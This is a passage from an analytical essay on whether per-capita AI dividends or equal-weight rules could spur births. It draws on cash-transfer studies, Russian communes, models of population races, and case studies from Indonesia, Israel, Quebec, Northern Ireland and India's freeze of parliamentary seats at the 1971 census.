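A per-capita dividend would pay adults whether or not they had children, and that money could itself affect births. The Finnish basic income experiment gives some idea of how. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58, chosen at random from about 175,000. The payment did not rise when a recipient had a baby, and the agency that ran the scheme deducted it from parental benefits. But recipients who found work kept the €560 on top of their wages, so a woman with a chance of a job gave up more money if she took time off to have a baby.

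Simanainen compared 462 women under 40 who received the money with 41,012 who did not. He left out births in the first eight months, since those pregnancies began before anyone knew about the payments. By the sixteenth month, about 2.2% of recipients had given birth, compared with 4.0% of the others. When the payments ended after two years, the figures were 5.9% and 7.8%. After 40 months they were 11.2% and 13.6%, a difference that chance could fairly easily produce in a group this small.

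His explanation is that women put off having children to take advantage of the extra earnings while the scheme lasted. But the gap had not closed sixteen months after the payments stopped, though it should have begun to if women had only postponed births. The relative difference was also largest among births from pregnancies in the scheme's first few months, whereas recipients did not work measurably more until the second year. Some women may have been looking for jobs before then. The experiment recorded births and employment but not women's reasons, so this remains a guess.

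Women whose partners received the money were more likely to give birth during the follow-up. About 30% did, compared with 23% of women whose partners were in the comparison group. This fits the idea that extra household income encourages births when it does not also make the mother's time more valuable. But the first group had only 126 women, so the difference is about nine mothers. By chance, the lottery also put more women who spoke a foreign language in that group, and such women had higher birth rates in the main sample. Adjusting for background characteristics reduced the estimated effect.

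Results elsewhere are just as mixed. In the 1970s, governments in North America tested a negative income tax, which tops up the incomes of people who earn little. Births fell in Gary, Indiana, rose in Manitoba, and did not change overall across the experiments. Studies of lottery winners find a small increase in births. Simanainen also cites a review of cash transfers in poorer countries, which found that most reduced births, except where families received more money for having more children.

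*COVID-19 emergency cash transfer and pregnancy in Brazil* draws the same distinction. Payments that depend on the number of children usually raise births, while research on unconditional payments is inconclusive. In Argentina, a monthly payment for each child in poor households led families who already had a child to have more, but had no significant effect on childless couples. If an AI dividend had the same effect, it would widen existing differences in family size, because only people who already had children would respond.

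Payments tied to children have not reversed low birth rates. The systematic review *Reversing fertility decline in Japan with foreign pro-natalist policies, 1990–2035* (2025) includes a study of Poland by Bokun, who linked cash transfers to a rise of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points in births among women aged 31 to 40 and a fall of 2.2 to 2.6 points among those aged 21 to 30. Poland has paid a monthly child allowance since 2016, but its total fertility rate was about 1.1 in 2024, lower than before the allowance began. In South Korea, the review reports that family benefits had their largest effect on women aged 35 to 39, whose birth rate rose by 5.9%. That is a respectable effect for a family policy, but South Korea still has one of the lowest birth rates in the world.

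### The Russian commune

Russian peasant communes applied a per-capita rule for longer, with land in place of cash. In much of Russia before the revolution, the commune controlled the fields and redivided them from time to time so that each household's land matched its size. Some communes counted males, some counted workers, and others counted everyone who had to eat. Chinese villages later did something similar. A household that had sons could expect more land at the next division, taken from neighbours who had none.

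Russian peasants did have very large families. At the end of the nineteenth century, women in European Russia had an average of about seven children, and nearly everyone married young. Some contemporaries blamed the commune, and in 1968 the demographer David Heer suggested that the commune's periodic redivision of land had helped keep births high.

It is hard to show that the land caused the births. Large households held more land, but under this rule they would have done so even if nobody had ever had a child to get more land. In the 1920s, the economist Alexander Chayanov argued more generally that the amount of land a peasant family worked depended on the family's size. Comparing regions is a better test. The Baltic provinces did not redivide land and had far fewer births, but they also differed in religion, literacy and age at marriage. In parts of Ukraine, birth rates were high even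 though households there commonly held their land permanently.

A family might also try to avoid receiving more land, because it came with taxes and other dues that could exceed what the land produced if the soil was poor. Parents who did want land in return for a birth faced a long and uncertain wait, because an 1893 law required general redivisions to be at least twelve years apart, and around a quarter of babies died in their first year.

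On some estates the rule rewarded marriage more directly than births. Steven Hoch described one such estate, Petrovskoe in Tambov province, in *Serfdom and Social Control in Russia* (1986). Land and labour duties there were allotted per married couple, and both the estate's managers and the heads of households pressed young people to marry early. In a society with little birth control, early marriage meant more children. Historians can therefore show that the system and large families went together, and can suggest a plausible way the system encouraged large families, but they can't say how many births the commune added.

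### Why a large AI dividend might be different

The effects found in the cash studies may not scale up with larger payments. The couples who respond to a small payment are those who were already close to having a child, and there may not be many more of them when the payment rises. The Alaskan estimate was 6.5 extra births a year per 1,000 women. If a larger payment had thirty times that effect, the birth rate would reach about 275 per 1,000, or roughly eight children per woman over a lifetime.

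The response might also suddenly become much stronger if a child's share more than covered the cost of raising the child, because having children could then become a way to earn a living. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income couple would spend about $234,000 on a child born in 2015 before the child turned 18. An Alaskan dividend of $1,500 a year comes to $27,000 over the same period, about a ninth of the cost, so someone who doesn't want children would still lose money by having one. None of the payments in these studies came close to covering the full cost, so we can learn very little from them about how people would respond to a payment that exceeded it.

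It is uncertain whether the adults' own income would lead them to have more children or fewer. Someone who already receives a large dividend has less need for a child's dividend. Richer parents also tend to spend more on each child, which is a standard explanation for why families became smaller as countries grew rich. The Israeli study found that the effect of income depended on how much a family already had. An equal dividend would raise nearly everyone on Earth to an income range for which the evidence comes from a small minority of people.

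Time could matter more than money. If AI does most paid work, parents lose no wages by staying at home, and the reason Simanainen gives for the lower birth rate in Finland disappears. Looking after a baby still takes hours that a person with a comfortable income could spend on something else. People who stopped at one or two children because they could not fit more around a job might have another, though probably not those who stopped because they didn't want to spend three more years changing nappies.

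The effect also depends on who controls the child's money. In Alaska, parents receive the payment and can spend it. If an AI dividend went into an account that the child could open only at 18, *p* in the earlier calculation would be close to zero, apart from whatever the parents hoped to receive in old age. The effect would also be weaker if people doubted that the rule would last, because a couple deciding whether to have a child would be relying on about eighteen years of payments.

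The cash studies provide little evidence about the effect of equal weight in decisions, because equal weight gives parents no money. A couple who had a child to strengthen their group under CEV would bear the cost themselves, and would change the group's share of the total weight by only about one part in eight billion. That would hardly motivate most people, although a few might be rich and determined enough to have enough children to make a difference.

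### How many children one person can have

A few men have already tried to have very large numbers of children. Pavel Durov, who founded the messaging service Telegram, says he has more than 100, most of them through sperm donation. In 2025 he told the French magazine *Le Point* that he would divide his fortune equally among them, but they could not access it for 30 years. Other people are raising the donor children, so Durov would not control their upbringing or any dividend they received.

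*The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that Xu Bo, a Chinese video game billionaire, has had a little over 100 children through surrogates in the United States, according to his company. In 2023 a Los Angeles judge refused to make him the legal parent of four more who were not yet born. The refusal could prevent him from controlling their money, but the children would still count under a per-capita rule.

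An earlier case came even closer to the worry about collective decisions. Mitsutoki Shigeta, the son of a Japanese billionaire, had at least 13 children with surrogates in Thailand, and a Bangkok court gave him custody of them in 2018. The founder of a clinic he had used told reporters that Shigeta wanted to win elections and thought a big family could vote for him. His lawyer said that he wanted heirs for the family businesses. Thirteen votes would rarely decide an election, and his children might not vote for him.

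As of 2026, surrogacy is legal and well established in parts of the United States, although many other countries forbid paying for it. It removes the limit on how many children one rich person can have, but a woman must still be pregnant for nine months for each birth. In the United States it usually costs between $100,000 and $200,000. At $150,000 a child, a group would have to spend $12 trillion to add 80 million people, 1% of the world's population. It would also need 80 million pregnancies, when the world has about 130 million births a year.

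An equal dividend would not make it profitable to have children through surrogates at today's level of output. World output is about $14,000 per person a year. If governments divided all of it equally, a child's share would come to about $250,000 by the age of 18, while surrogacy and the ordinary costs of raising an American child come to about $380,000. If output rose tenfold, a child's share would far exceed today's costs, but surrogacy would also become more expensive. Women who already received $140,000 a year would want much more money to carry a stranger's child, and many would refuse at any price. Surrogates would therefore be scarce for as long as pregnancy depended on willing women.

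Eggs grown from skin cells alone would let one couple have thousands of embryos, but someone would still have to carry them, so the supply of eggs is the less important limit. Researchers in Japan have bred healthy mice from such eggs, but as of 2026 nobody had reported a human birth by this method. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University described another approach. They put the nucleus of a human skin cell into a donated egg and induced it to discard half its chromosomes. About 9% of the 82 eggs they fertilised grew for around six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The team expected to need at least another decade before trying the method in patients. It uses up one donated egg each time, so it would not increase the supply of eggs.

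An artificial womb could end that dependence, but only if it worked for the whole pregnancy. Existing research covers only the early and late stages. In 2017 doctors in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in a fluid-filled bag, and they hope to use a similar device for babies born at about 22 to 24 weeks. Advisers to American regulators met in 2023 to discuss what a first human trial would require. For the early stage, scientists in Israel have grown mouse embryos outside the womb for about six days, through the stage when organs begin to form. As of 2026, no laboratory can support a human embryo through the months in between.

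Then someone would have to bring the children up. In 2026 parents can buy cots that rock a crying baby and software that tutors a schoolchild, but no machine they could safely leave in charge of an infant. Orphanages, the cheapest kind of mass childcare, have a bad record. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers moved randomly chosen young children from Romanian orphanages into foster families, and those children later scored higher on intelligence tests than those who stayed. Machines might eventually give each child more attention than overworked orphanage staff could, but someone who had children only for their dividends would have a reason to spend as little on them as possible.

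Births would also be a less reliable source of influence if one person had thousands of children. Amish and Haredi children grow up among relatives, neighbours and schools that share a way of life, which gives them reasons to stay. A founder with 10,000 children could provide little of that himself. If machines managed to bring them up to share his aims, his side could grow much faster than any religious community. Otherwise, he would have added 10,000 people who counted equally and had no particular reason to agree with him.

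## When groups compete in numbers

In a population race, whole groups compete by raising their birth rates, because each group's share depends on its size relative to the others. This differs from a couple having a child to collect another dividend, which they can do without anyone else in their group. Economists study population races with the models they use for lobbying and arms races, where rivals spend resources to win more of something that already exists.

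### A simple population race

Suppose groups A and B will divide a prize worth *V* in proportion to the number of children each adds, and each child costs *c*, excluding what the parents would gladly have spent for the child's own sake. If A adds *x* children and B adds *y*, A receives *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) and pays *cx*. A does best to add children until the last one brings in exactly what it costs, which happens when *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = *c*. B faces the same choice, so each group adds *V*/(4*c*) children.

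With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per child, each group adds 25 children and receives half the prize, just as it would have if both had added only one. But the groups have spent 50 between them, half the prize, so each is left with 25. Ten equal groups would together spend 90% of the prize.

Neither A nor B can safely hold back. If both agreed to stop at 10 children, each would keep 40 after costs. But if A broke the agreement and added about 22 instead of 10, it would take 68% of the prize and keep about 47, while B would keep only 22.

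This calculation leaves out the people already in each group. Counting them, as a per-capita rule does, weakens the incentive to have children, because part of a newborn's share comes from other members of the same group. If each group starts with 10 members, each adds 15 children instead of 25. If each starts with 25 or more, neither adds any. A group with a fraction *s* of the population gains only 1 − *s* of each newborn's share. A birth is therefore worth more to a small group than to a large one, and a group with half the population gains from a birth only if a share is worth more than twice what a child costs.

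### Who has the children

So far A and B have each acted as one person. In practice couples decide whether to have children, and they pay most of the cost. Suppose the *m* members of each group split its winnings equally but pay for their own children. A parent then pays all of *c* but receives only 1/*m* of what the child wins for the group. The incentive to have a child falls by a factor of *m*, and so does the number of children each group adds, to *V*/(4*cm*). With 100 members in each group, the total falls from 25 children to a quarter of a child, and in a nation of millions it is practically zero.

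Economists call this a free-rider problem. Everyone in the group benefits from its size, whoever has the children, so each couple would rather leave having them to others. A dividend avoids much of the problem if parents control the child's money. The problem is worst when the prize is something the whole group enjoys together, such as a parliamentary majority, an official language or the position of a border.

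A group could overcome this problem by taxing its members and paying parents roughly what their child is worth to everyone else, which is much easier for a government than for a movement. A group could also enforce a norm, so that couples with few children lose standing among their neighbours, but this works only while people care about their neighbours' opinion and cannot easily leave. Loyalty could also motivate members. If people valued each fellow member's gain at a tenth of their own, their motive to have more children would rise to about a tenth of what it would be if the group acted as one. That would be an extraordinary degree of concern for millions of strangers, although people do sometimes die for their country.

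Speeches that call for more children are weak evidence that groups are competing in numbers, because the leaders who give them, as some Indian politicians recently have, bear almost none of the cost of raising those children.

### Clans sharing a harvest

De la Croix and Dottori (2008), in *Easter Island’s collapse*, built a fuller model in which two clans live on one island. Nobody has secure property rights, so in every generation the clans bargain over the harvest. If they failed to agree, they would fight, and the winner would take whatever was left. They always reach an agreement, but what each clan could expect from a war determines the terms.

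If clans A and B have *N*₁ and *N*₂ adults, A would win a war with probability π = *N*₁^μ/(*N*₁^μ + *N*₂^μ), where μ measures how decisive numbers are. A clan with 60% of the adults would win 60% of the time if μ is 1 and about 69% if μ is 2. War would destroy a fraction ω of the harvest. A's negotiated share is γω + (1 − ω)π, where γ stands for advantages unrelated to numbers, such as better land or a leader's religious authority. If war would destroy nothing, the share depends on size alone, and size matters less the more war would destroy.

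Each clan chooses its number of children per adult before the bargaining, taking the other clan's choice as given. Children support their parents in old age and strengthen the clan's position in the next negotiation. But they are a burden to raise, and they leave less of the harvest for each person. Under a range of conditions, if one clan has more children, the other does best by having more too, which can start a race.

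In the simplest case, μ is 1, war is costless, raising children is no burden and the harvest doesn't depend on labour. A then has (*N*₂/*N*₁)^(1/3) children per adult and B has (*N*₁/*N*₂)^(1/3), so the smaller clan has more children per adult. If A starts with 90 adults and B with 100, A has about 1.04 children per adult and B about 0.97. The clans converge on the same size, and the island's total population hardly changes.

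In this case the clans divide the harvest exactly by headcount, as a per-capita rule would. Births rise sharply when numbers matter more than proportionally. With μ at 1.3 and a war that would destroy a tenth of the harvest, A has 1.47 children per adult and B has 1.36, and the population grows by about 40% in a generation. A majority vote resembles a high μ, since a small lead in numbers can bring a large gain in power. But the effect is mild in the simplest case partly because of how de la Croix and Dottori assume children divide the cost of supporting their parents, so that case doesn't prove that a per-capita rule would be safe.

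A race ends in collapse when the population uses up resources faster than they regrow. Resources can last only if the number of adults settles below δ/*b*, where δ is the natural regrowth rate per generation and *b* is the drain from each adult. With the paper's values, the limit is about 667 adults. In one simulation, with μ at 1.22 and ω at 0.4, resources run out after ten generations, or about 200 years. In another, with μ at 1.12 and ω at 0.5, births fall as resources shrink, and the island recovers. The clans in both simulations foresee everything that will happen in their own lifetimes. Those in the first ruin the island because they don't care enough about what happens afterwards.

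De la Croix and Dottori contrast Easter Island with Tikopia, a much smaller Pacific island whose population stayed near 1,200 for centuries. Cyclones and gardens that needed constant work would have made war more harmful there, and razor-sharp rock probably helped defenders against larger attacking forces. Tikopians also limited births through celibacy, contraception, abortion and infanticide, and their chiefs preached zero population growth in a yearly address. But nobody has measured μ or ω on either island, so the comparison shows only that the model can be made to fit both histories as De la Croix and Dottori understood them.

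### Did Easter Island collapse?

They relied on the usual history of Easter Island, which is probably wrong. In that account, the population passed 10,000 between 1400 and 1600, then crashed amid hunger and war, leaving about 3,000 people when Europeans arrived in 1722.

A crash on that scale should have left traces in the DNA of the survivors' descendants. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who lived after the supposed collapse. They compared these genomes with simulated populations with and without a crash, and rejected a severe crash in the 1600s.

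Radiocarbon dates lead to a similar conclusion. DiNapoli and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, found fairly steady population growth until Europeans arrived. They couldn't tell which of their four models was best, perhaps because they had too few dates, because forest loss and climate had too little effect on the population, or both. But none of the models supported an earlier collapse. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, concluded that the stone-covered gardens where islanders grew sweet potatoes could not have fed the large population in the usual account.

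Some researchers disagree. Christopher Stevenson, an archaeologist who worked on earlier, larger estimates of the gardens, told Science News that Davis and colleagues had trained their software on data from near the coast and so missed gardens in the uplands. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (2020) also uses radiocarbon dates and shows several generations-long declines before European contact. The genetic study doesn't rule out smaller declines like these, but it is strong evidence against the catastrophe that de la Croix and Dottori set out to explain. Their model therefore remains a theory of how a population race could ruin a society, with no known example.

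### Religious groups in Indonesia

Modern censuses allow a more direct test. *Strategic Fertility, Education Choices, and Conflicts in Deeply Divided Societies* (Bezin, Chabé-Ferret and de la Croix, 2025) adapts the clan model so that a group's power depends on education as well as numbers. If every couple decides alone, a group's size doesn't affect its birth rate, because no couple can noticeably change the group's power. If the group can set a norm that everyone follows, a small group has more to gain than a large one from extra children and better schooling. Under this theory, a link between group size and births would suggest that groups were coordinating.

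Bezin and colleagues used samples from five Indonesian censuses between 1971 and 2010, covering 269 regencies (districts roughly comparable to counties). They chose Indonesia partly because religion matters in local politics and corruption is widespread, so a group with more power can expect more jobs and public money. For each person, they calculated the share of the regency's population that had the same religion. They then looked at the number of children born to 3.2 million women aged 45 to 59 and the schooling of 6.2 million people aged 26 to 32.

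Women in the second-lowest tenth by group size had about 4 surviving children, compared with 3.6 for women in a group of median size. Young adults in that tenth also had about half a year more schooling. The very smallest groups, in the bottom 5%, had about as few children as the largest majorities, but their young adults averaged ten years of schooling, roughly two more than most others. Bezin and colleagues suggest that these groups spent so much on each child's education that large families became too expensive.

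The pattern held after they adjusted for women's own schooling, marital status and religion, for child mortality and average schooling in the regency, and for whether people lived in towns. It also held when they left out migrants. But they had no independent source of change in group size, such as a border that suddenly moved, and they acknowledge that unmeasured differences could distort the results.

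Family planning policy could explain some of the difference of 0.4 children. Muslims make up almost 88% of the sample, so most people above the lowest tenth are Muslims living where Muslims are already a majority. The difference therefore comes mainly from comparing Muslims in mixed regencies with Muslims in regencies where nearly everyone is Muslim. Many of the nearly uniform regencies are on Java. Indonesia's national family planning programme began on Java and Bali in 1970 and reached the other islands later, which would have lowered births on Java first whether or not anyone cared about religious balance. A comparison of neighbouring groups within the same regency would be more convincing.

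One of the paper's examples is the Batak of northern Sumatra, about half of whom are Christian. A traditional wedding poem wishes the couple 17 sons and 16 daughters, and an ethnographer explained that people thought families with many sons could better defend their property. This suggests a motive for having a large family, though it seems to concern the household's strength more than the religious group's. Births among Christian Batak fell during the 1980s as parents put more emphasis on education.

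Results from other countries are mixed. In Malaysia, China and Senegal, smaller groups tended to have more children and more schooling. In Thailand, group size made little difference to births, and in Ethiopia and Mozambique, smaller groups had fewer children but more schooling. The Chinese result is hard to interpret because the one-child policy restricted the Han majority much more than it restricted minorities. Bezin and colleagues treat the policy as the Han choosing a low birth rate, though a group competing in numbers would normally want a high one.

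### Israelis and Palestinians

In political conflicts, people often mix up what leaders asked for, what their opponents accused them of, and how many children couples had. These can differ widely. The best-known example is the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians.

Israeli and Palestinian leaders have both treated births as a national concern. In 1949 David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, introduced a cash prize for mothers of ten living children. The government dropped it about a decade later, after many of the prizes had gone to Arab women. Ben-Gurion later compared Jewish women who chose to have fewer than four children to soldiers who avoid military service. Journalists have long attributed to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat the remark that the womb of the Arab woman was his best weapon.

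Opponents have described the other side's births as a threat even when nobody was urging that side to have more children. In 2003 Benjamin Netanyahu, then finance minister, said that Israel's demographic problem lay with its own Arab citizens. Their birth rate was already falling. Muslim women in Israel had more than nine children on average in the 1960s and have fewer than three today. In the West Bank and Gaza, the Palestinian statistics bureau recorded a fall from 6.0 children per woman in 1997 to 3.8 in 2017–2019. In Israel, the rate for Jewish women rose from about 2.6 in the 1990s to about 3, and by 2020 it had caught up with the rate for Muslim women.

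Some of this history is consistent with a race to have more children. Palestinian births rose during the uprising that began in 1987, and the demographer Philippe Fargues linked high birth rates on both sides partly to the conflict. But many Palestinian girls also married earlier during that uprising, when the Israeli army had closed schools. Births then fell during the far bloodier second uprising, from 2000 to 2005, which would be surprising if Palestinians had been having children mainly to strengthen their side.

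The Israeli state had the means to overcome the free-rider problem. From 1970 until the 1990s it paid larger child allowances to the families of army veterans, which excluded most Arab citizens. It still pays for fertility treatment for both Jewish and Arab citizens until a couple has two children. Israelis also have strong family and religious reasons to want children, so nobody can say how much of the rise since the 1990s comes from national rivalry.

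The weight a group gains from a birth also depends on whom the rule counts. About seven million Jews and seven million Palestinians live between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, but Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza can't vote in Israeli elections. Births there add no votes in Israel's parliament, though they would matter a great deal in a single state with equal votes. Migration has changed the balance faster than either side's births. About a million people came to Israel from the former Soviet Union after 1989, many more than a small rise in the birth rate could have added in the same time.

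### Quebec's revenge of the cradle

French Canadians called their large families *la revanche des berceaux* (the revenge of the cradle), meaning revenge for Britain's conquest of New France in 1760. The Jesuit Louis Lalande helped make the phrase famous in 1918, when he praised large families as a way to hold their own against the English. De la Croix and Dottori mention in a footnote that many people see Quebec as an example of a population race because its population more than doubled in 40 years in the mid-nineteenth century.

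French settlers in Quebec already had about seven children per family before the British conquest, when there was no British majority to outnumber. They married young, land was plentiful, and the Catholic Church disapproved of limiting births. Priests continued to press couples to have children long after the conquest, so Quebec did have an institution that could enforce a norm. It is much harder to tell whether the priests had national politics in mind or only Catholic doctrine.

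People of French origin made up about 31% of Canadians in 1871 and 30% in 1961, though English-speaking Protestants sometimes feared that the French would take over the country. French Canadians' higher birth rate roughly offset the immigrants who joined the English-speaking population and the 900,000 or so French Canadians who left for the United States between 1840 and 1930.

Births then fell just as Quebec nationalism was gaining strength. Women had about four children on average in the late 1950s and about two by 1970. The Parti Québécois, which wanted independence, won power in 1976. A year later its government required most immigrants' children to attend French-language schools. This was a more practical way to keep French dominant than raising the birth rate, since it applied to children already living in Quebec. When Quebec began paying a bonus for births in 1988, its birth rate was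 well below replacement.

### Northern Ireland

Under a 1998 agreement between Britain, Ireland and most of Northern Ireland's parties, Northern Ireland can leave the United Kingdom and join the Republic of Ireland if a majority there votes for it. Most unionists, who oppose this, come from Protestant families, and most nationalists, who want it, come from Catholic ones. A small change in the size of either group could therefore decide which country people live in, which should encourage each group to try to have more children than the other.

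Protestants had been talking about Catholic family size for decades before that. In 1969, just after he resigned as prime minister of Northern Ireland, Terence O'Neill said that Catholics with good jobs and houses would live like Protestants and refuse to have 18 children. Nationalist leaders who campaigned for births are much harder to find. The Catholic Church opposed contraception everywhere, and families were at least as large in the Republic, where Catholics were already a huge majority.

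In Northern Ireland, Catholics had more children than Protestants for most of the twentieth century. Yet they were about 34% of the population in 1926 and only 35% in 1961, because more than half of emigrants were Catholic. Their share rose once fewer of them emigrated. In the 2021 census, 45.7% of people were Catholic or came from a Catholic background, and 43.5% were Protestant or came from another Christian background.

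By then the change no longer had much to do with births. Between 2011 and 2021 the Catholic share rose by only 0.6 percentage points, while the Protestant share fell by almost five. Protestants were older on average, and more people had no religious background. The change also didn't bring nationalists a larger share of the vote. Parties that want a united Ireland won about 40% in the 1998 election for Northern Ireland's assembly and roughly the same in 2022. A growing number of people describe themselves as neither unionist nor nationalist.

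### Accusations of outbreeding

Majorities often accuse minorities of trying to outbreed them. The best-known modern form of the accusation comes from the French writer Renaud Camus, who claimed in his 2011 book *Le Grand Remplacement* (*The Great Replacement*) that elites were replacing Europeans with non-European immigrants, mostly Muslims. His followers often point to birth rates. Whether the population is changing is a separate question from whether anyone is changing it on purpose.

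In 2017 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, estimated that Muslims were 4.9% of the population of the European Union, Norway and Switzerland. Muslim women there had 2.6 children on average, compared with 1.6 for other women. If all migration had stopped in 2016, Pew expected the Muslim share to reach 7.4% by 2050, because Muslims were younger and had more children. With high migration it would reach 14%. If Muslims kept outgrowing the rest of the population at the rate in the no-migration projection, they would become half the population almost two centuries after 2050. That difference in growth probably wouldn't last, because the daughters of immigrants usually have families closer in size to those in the country where they grow up.

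There is very little evidence that anyone planned the change. The closest thing to an order came in 2017, when Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, urged Turks living in Europe to have five children. He had been asking women in Turkey to have at least three since 2008, but the country's birth rate fell from about 2.1 children per woman in 2017 to about 1.5 in 2024. If a president with a government's resources can't persuade people to have three children, a secret plan to make scattered immigrants have five seems very unlikely.

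Hindu nationalists make a similar accusation against Muslims in India, who do have more children than Hindus on average. Muslims rose from 9.8% of the population in 1951 to 14.2% in 2011. But India's national health surveys show that the Muslim birth rate fell from 4.4 children per woman in 1992–93 to 2.4 in 2019–21, while the Hindu rate fell from 3.3 to 1.9, more than halving the gap. Poverty and girls' schooling explain part of the remaining difference. Muslims would be unlikely to cut their births faster than Hindus if they were trying to compete with them in numbers.

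Accusing a group of trying to outnumber others can do great harm even where no group is trying to. In 2013 local authorities in western Myanmar reaffirmed a two-child limit for the Rohingya, a Muslim minority whom many Buddhists accused of multiplying too fast. In 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He had named his manifesto after Camus's theory and began it with a complaint about birth rates.

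## India's parliamentary seats and the 1971 population

India divides the seats in the lower house of its parliament, the Lok Sabha, among its states. The constitution originally tied each state's seats to its population at the latest census, so a state that grew slowly could lose seats to one that grew fast. In 1976 parliament suspended this rule, and each state's seats still follow the 1971 census. In December 2026 both houses voted to keep the same proportions until 2051. The freeze prevents differences in birth rates from shifting seats between states, but it leaves states that have grown faster since 1971 with fewer seats per person.

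### From recounts to a freeze

Parliament redistributed seats after the censuses of 1951, 1961 and 1971, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Delimitation, the Indian term for this process, sets the number of seats each state gets and the constituency boundaries within it. The house grew from 494 seats to 543 over those years, so most states could lose share without losing seats. Madras, now Tamil Nadu, was an exception and went from 41 seats to 39 in the 1960s.

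These recounts caused little trouble, partly because the regions were growing at similar rates. According to a data analysis in Hindustan Times, the Hindi belt (the states of northern and central India where most people speak Hindi) had 1.58 times as many people as the five southern states in 1951 and 1.64 times as many in 1971.

By the mid-1970s the national government was pressing every state to lower its birth rate, and some states complained that the seat rule would penalise them for succeeding. Karan Singh, the health minister, accepted the complaint in his 1976 policy statement, which appears in NPTEL's *Population Policy Statement by Dr. Karan Singh*. He announced that the government would base representation on the 1971 population figures until 2001. It would also use those figures wherever population affected grants or shares of tax revenue, and would tie 8% of its assistance for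 state plans to performance in family planning. Singh argued that the existing rule favoured states that did badly at family planning, though he did not accuse any state of neglecting it to gain seats.

Parliament passed the freeze as part of the 42nd Amendment during the Emergency of 1975–77, when Indira Gandhi's government jailed opponents and censored the press. The freeze was part of a population policy under which officials sterilised millions of people, many by force.

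The freeze would have ended with the first census after 2000. Parliament extended it in 2001 to the first census after 2026, and the president signed the amendment in February 2002. The law minister, Arun Jaitley, wrote in the statement of reasons attached to *The Constitution (Eighty-fourth Amendment) Act, 2002* that the extension was "a motivational measure" to help state governments stabilise their populations.

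In the Lok Sabha debate recorded in *Consideration of the Constitution (Ninety-First) Amendment Bill, 2000* (2001), Shivraj Patil, a Congress MP, said that India's population had kept growing after 1976 and that there was no reason to think freezing the number of seats would stop it. "Whom are we trying to hoodwink?" he asked. He thought a law like Rajasthan's, which barred people with more than two children from standing in local elections, would do more. He still voted for the freeze because his party supported it.

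Patil had found a real weakness in the freeze. It stops states from gaining seats by growing, which removes a reason to neglect family planning, but it gives no extra seats to states that lower their birth rates.

Until 2001 the freeze also kept officials from redrawing constituency boundaries within each state, and some constituencies became far larger than others. By 1998 Outer Delhi had 2.93 million voters, while Chandni Chowk, in the same city, had 370,000. The 2001 amendment therefore let officials redraw boundaries within each state using newer census figures. It also let them update the number of seats reserved for the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with a long history of exclusion, to match their share of the population. So a district or caste that had grown faster than others in its state could gain seats from them.

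### What a recount would change

Surya and Sriram (2026), in *Issues for Consideration*, calculated how many seats each state would have if the Lok Sabha stayed at its present size and seats were allocated according to the 2011 census, the latest for which India has published population figures. The table gives their results for some of the most affected states, along with the current number of people per seat.

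| State | Seats now | Seats on 2011 figures | People per seat now, 2011 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 20 | 15 | 1.67 |
| Tamil Nadu | 39 | 32 | 1.85 |
| Andhra Pradesh and Telangana | 42 | 38 | 2.01 |
| Karnataka | 28 | 27 | 2.18 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 89 | 2.50 |
| Bihar | 40 | 46 | 2.60 |
| Rajasthan | 25 | 30 | 2.74 |

Their figures for all of India add up to 548 seats, not 543, mainly because they rounded each state's number separately. In a real redistribution, a few states would get one seat fewer than these figures show.

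The five southern states would fall from 129 seats to about 112, because they now hold 23.8% of the house but had only about 21% of the population in 2011. Some published figures are badly wrong. The *Hindustan Times* analysis swaps the South's share of seats with the 5.2% held by small states and territories. Onmanorama's *Delimitation Bill* says redistribution would have cut the South's share to under 5% and left Kerala with 12 seats, but Kerala had 2.8% of India's people in 2011, which comes to 15 seats.

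The Hindi belt had 1.64 times as many people as the South in 1971 and 2.17 times as many in 2011. This means its population grew only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than the South's. Government projections put the ratio at 2.63 in 2036, though they rest on old data because India did not hold its 2021 census on time. At the same pace, the ratio would be close to 3 by 2051.

These changes affect how much a vote is worth. In 2011 a seat in the Hindi belt represented about 30% more people than a seat in the South. If the projections are right, the difference will be nearly 60% in 2036, and it could reach about 75% by 2051.

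Differences in births explain much, but not all, of the divergence. Kerala reached replacement fertility in 1988, according to Outlook India's *From 543 to 816*, while women in Bihar were still having an average of three children each in the 2019–21 national survey. But a state's growth also depends on its age structure, deaths and migration, as Vasudevan (2026) points out in *Why South India Wants More Babies*. A state with many young adults keeps growing for decades after its families become smaller.

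Falling mortality matters because death rates in much of the north had further to fall. In the early 1970s, a baby born in Uttar Pradesh was far more likely to die in infancy than one born in Kerala. As more babies survived in Uttar Pradesh, its population grew faster even if women had no more children than before. Part of such a state's growth since 1971 therefore reflects better child survival, not a failure of family planning.

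Migration can raise or lower a region's share of the population. Alistair McMillan, who criticised the freeze soon after the 2001 census, noted that Delhi and Chandigarh had grown at about twice the national rate, largely because of migration from the countryside. Many workers from Bihar and Uttar Pradesh have since settled in southern cities, where a census counts them as part of the South's population. Without them, the South's share would have fallen further.

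### Calls for more children

For most of the freeze, southern leaders encouraged small families. As 2026 approached, some of them began to ask for larger ones.

M. K. Stalin, chief minister of Tamil Nadu until 2026, most clearly cited parliamentary seats as a reason to have more children. At a mass wedding in Chennai in October 2024, he mentioned a Tamil blessing that wishes a couple 16 kinds of wealth and joked that people might now think of having 16 children instead, since the state could lose seats. In March 2025, he told a wedding party that Tamil Nadu was suffering for its success in family planning and that newlyweds should have children straight away.

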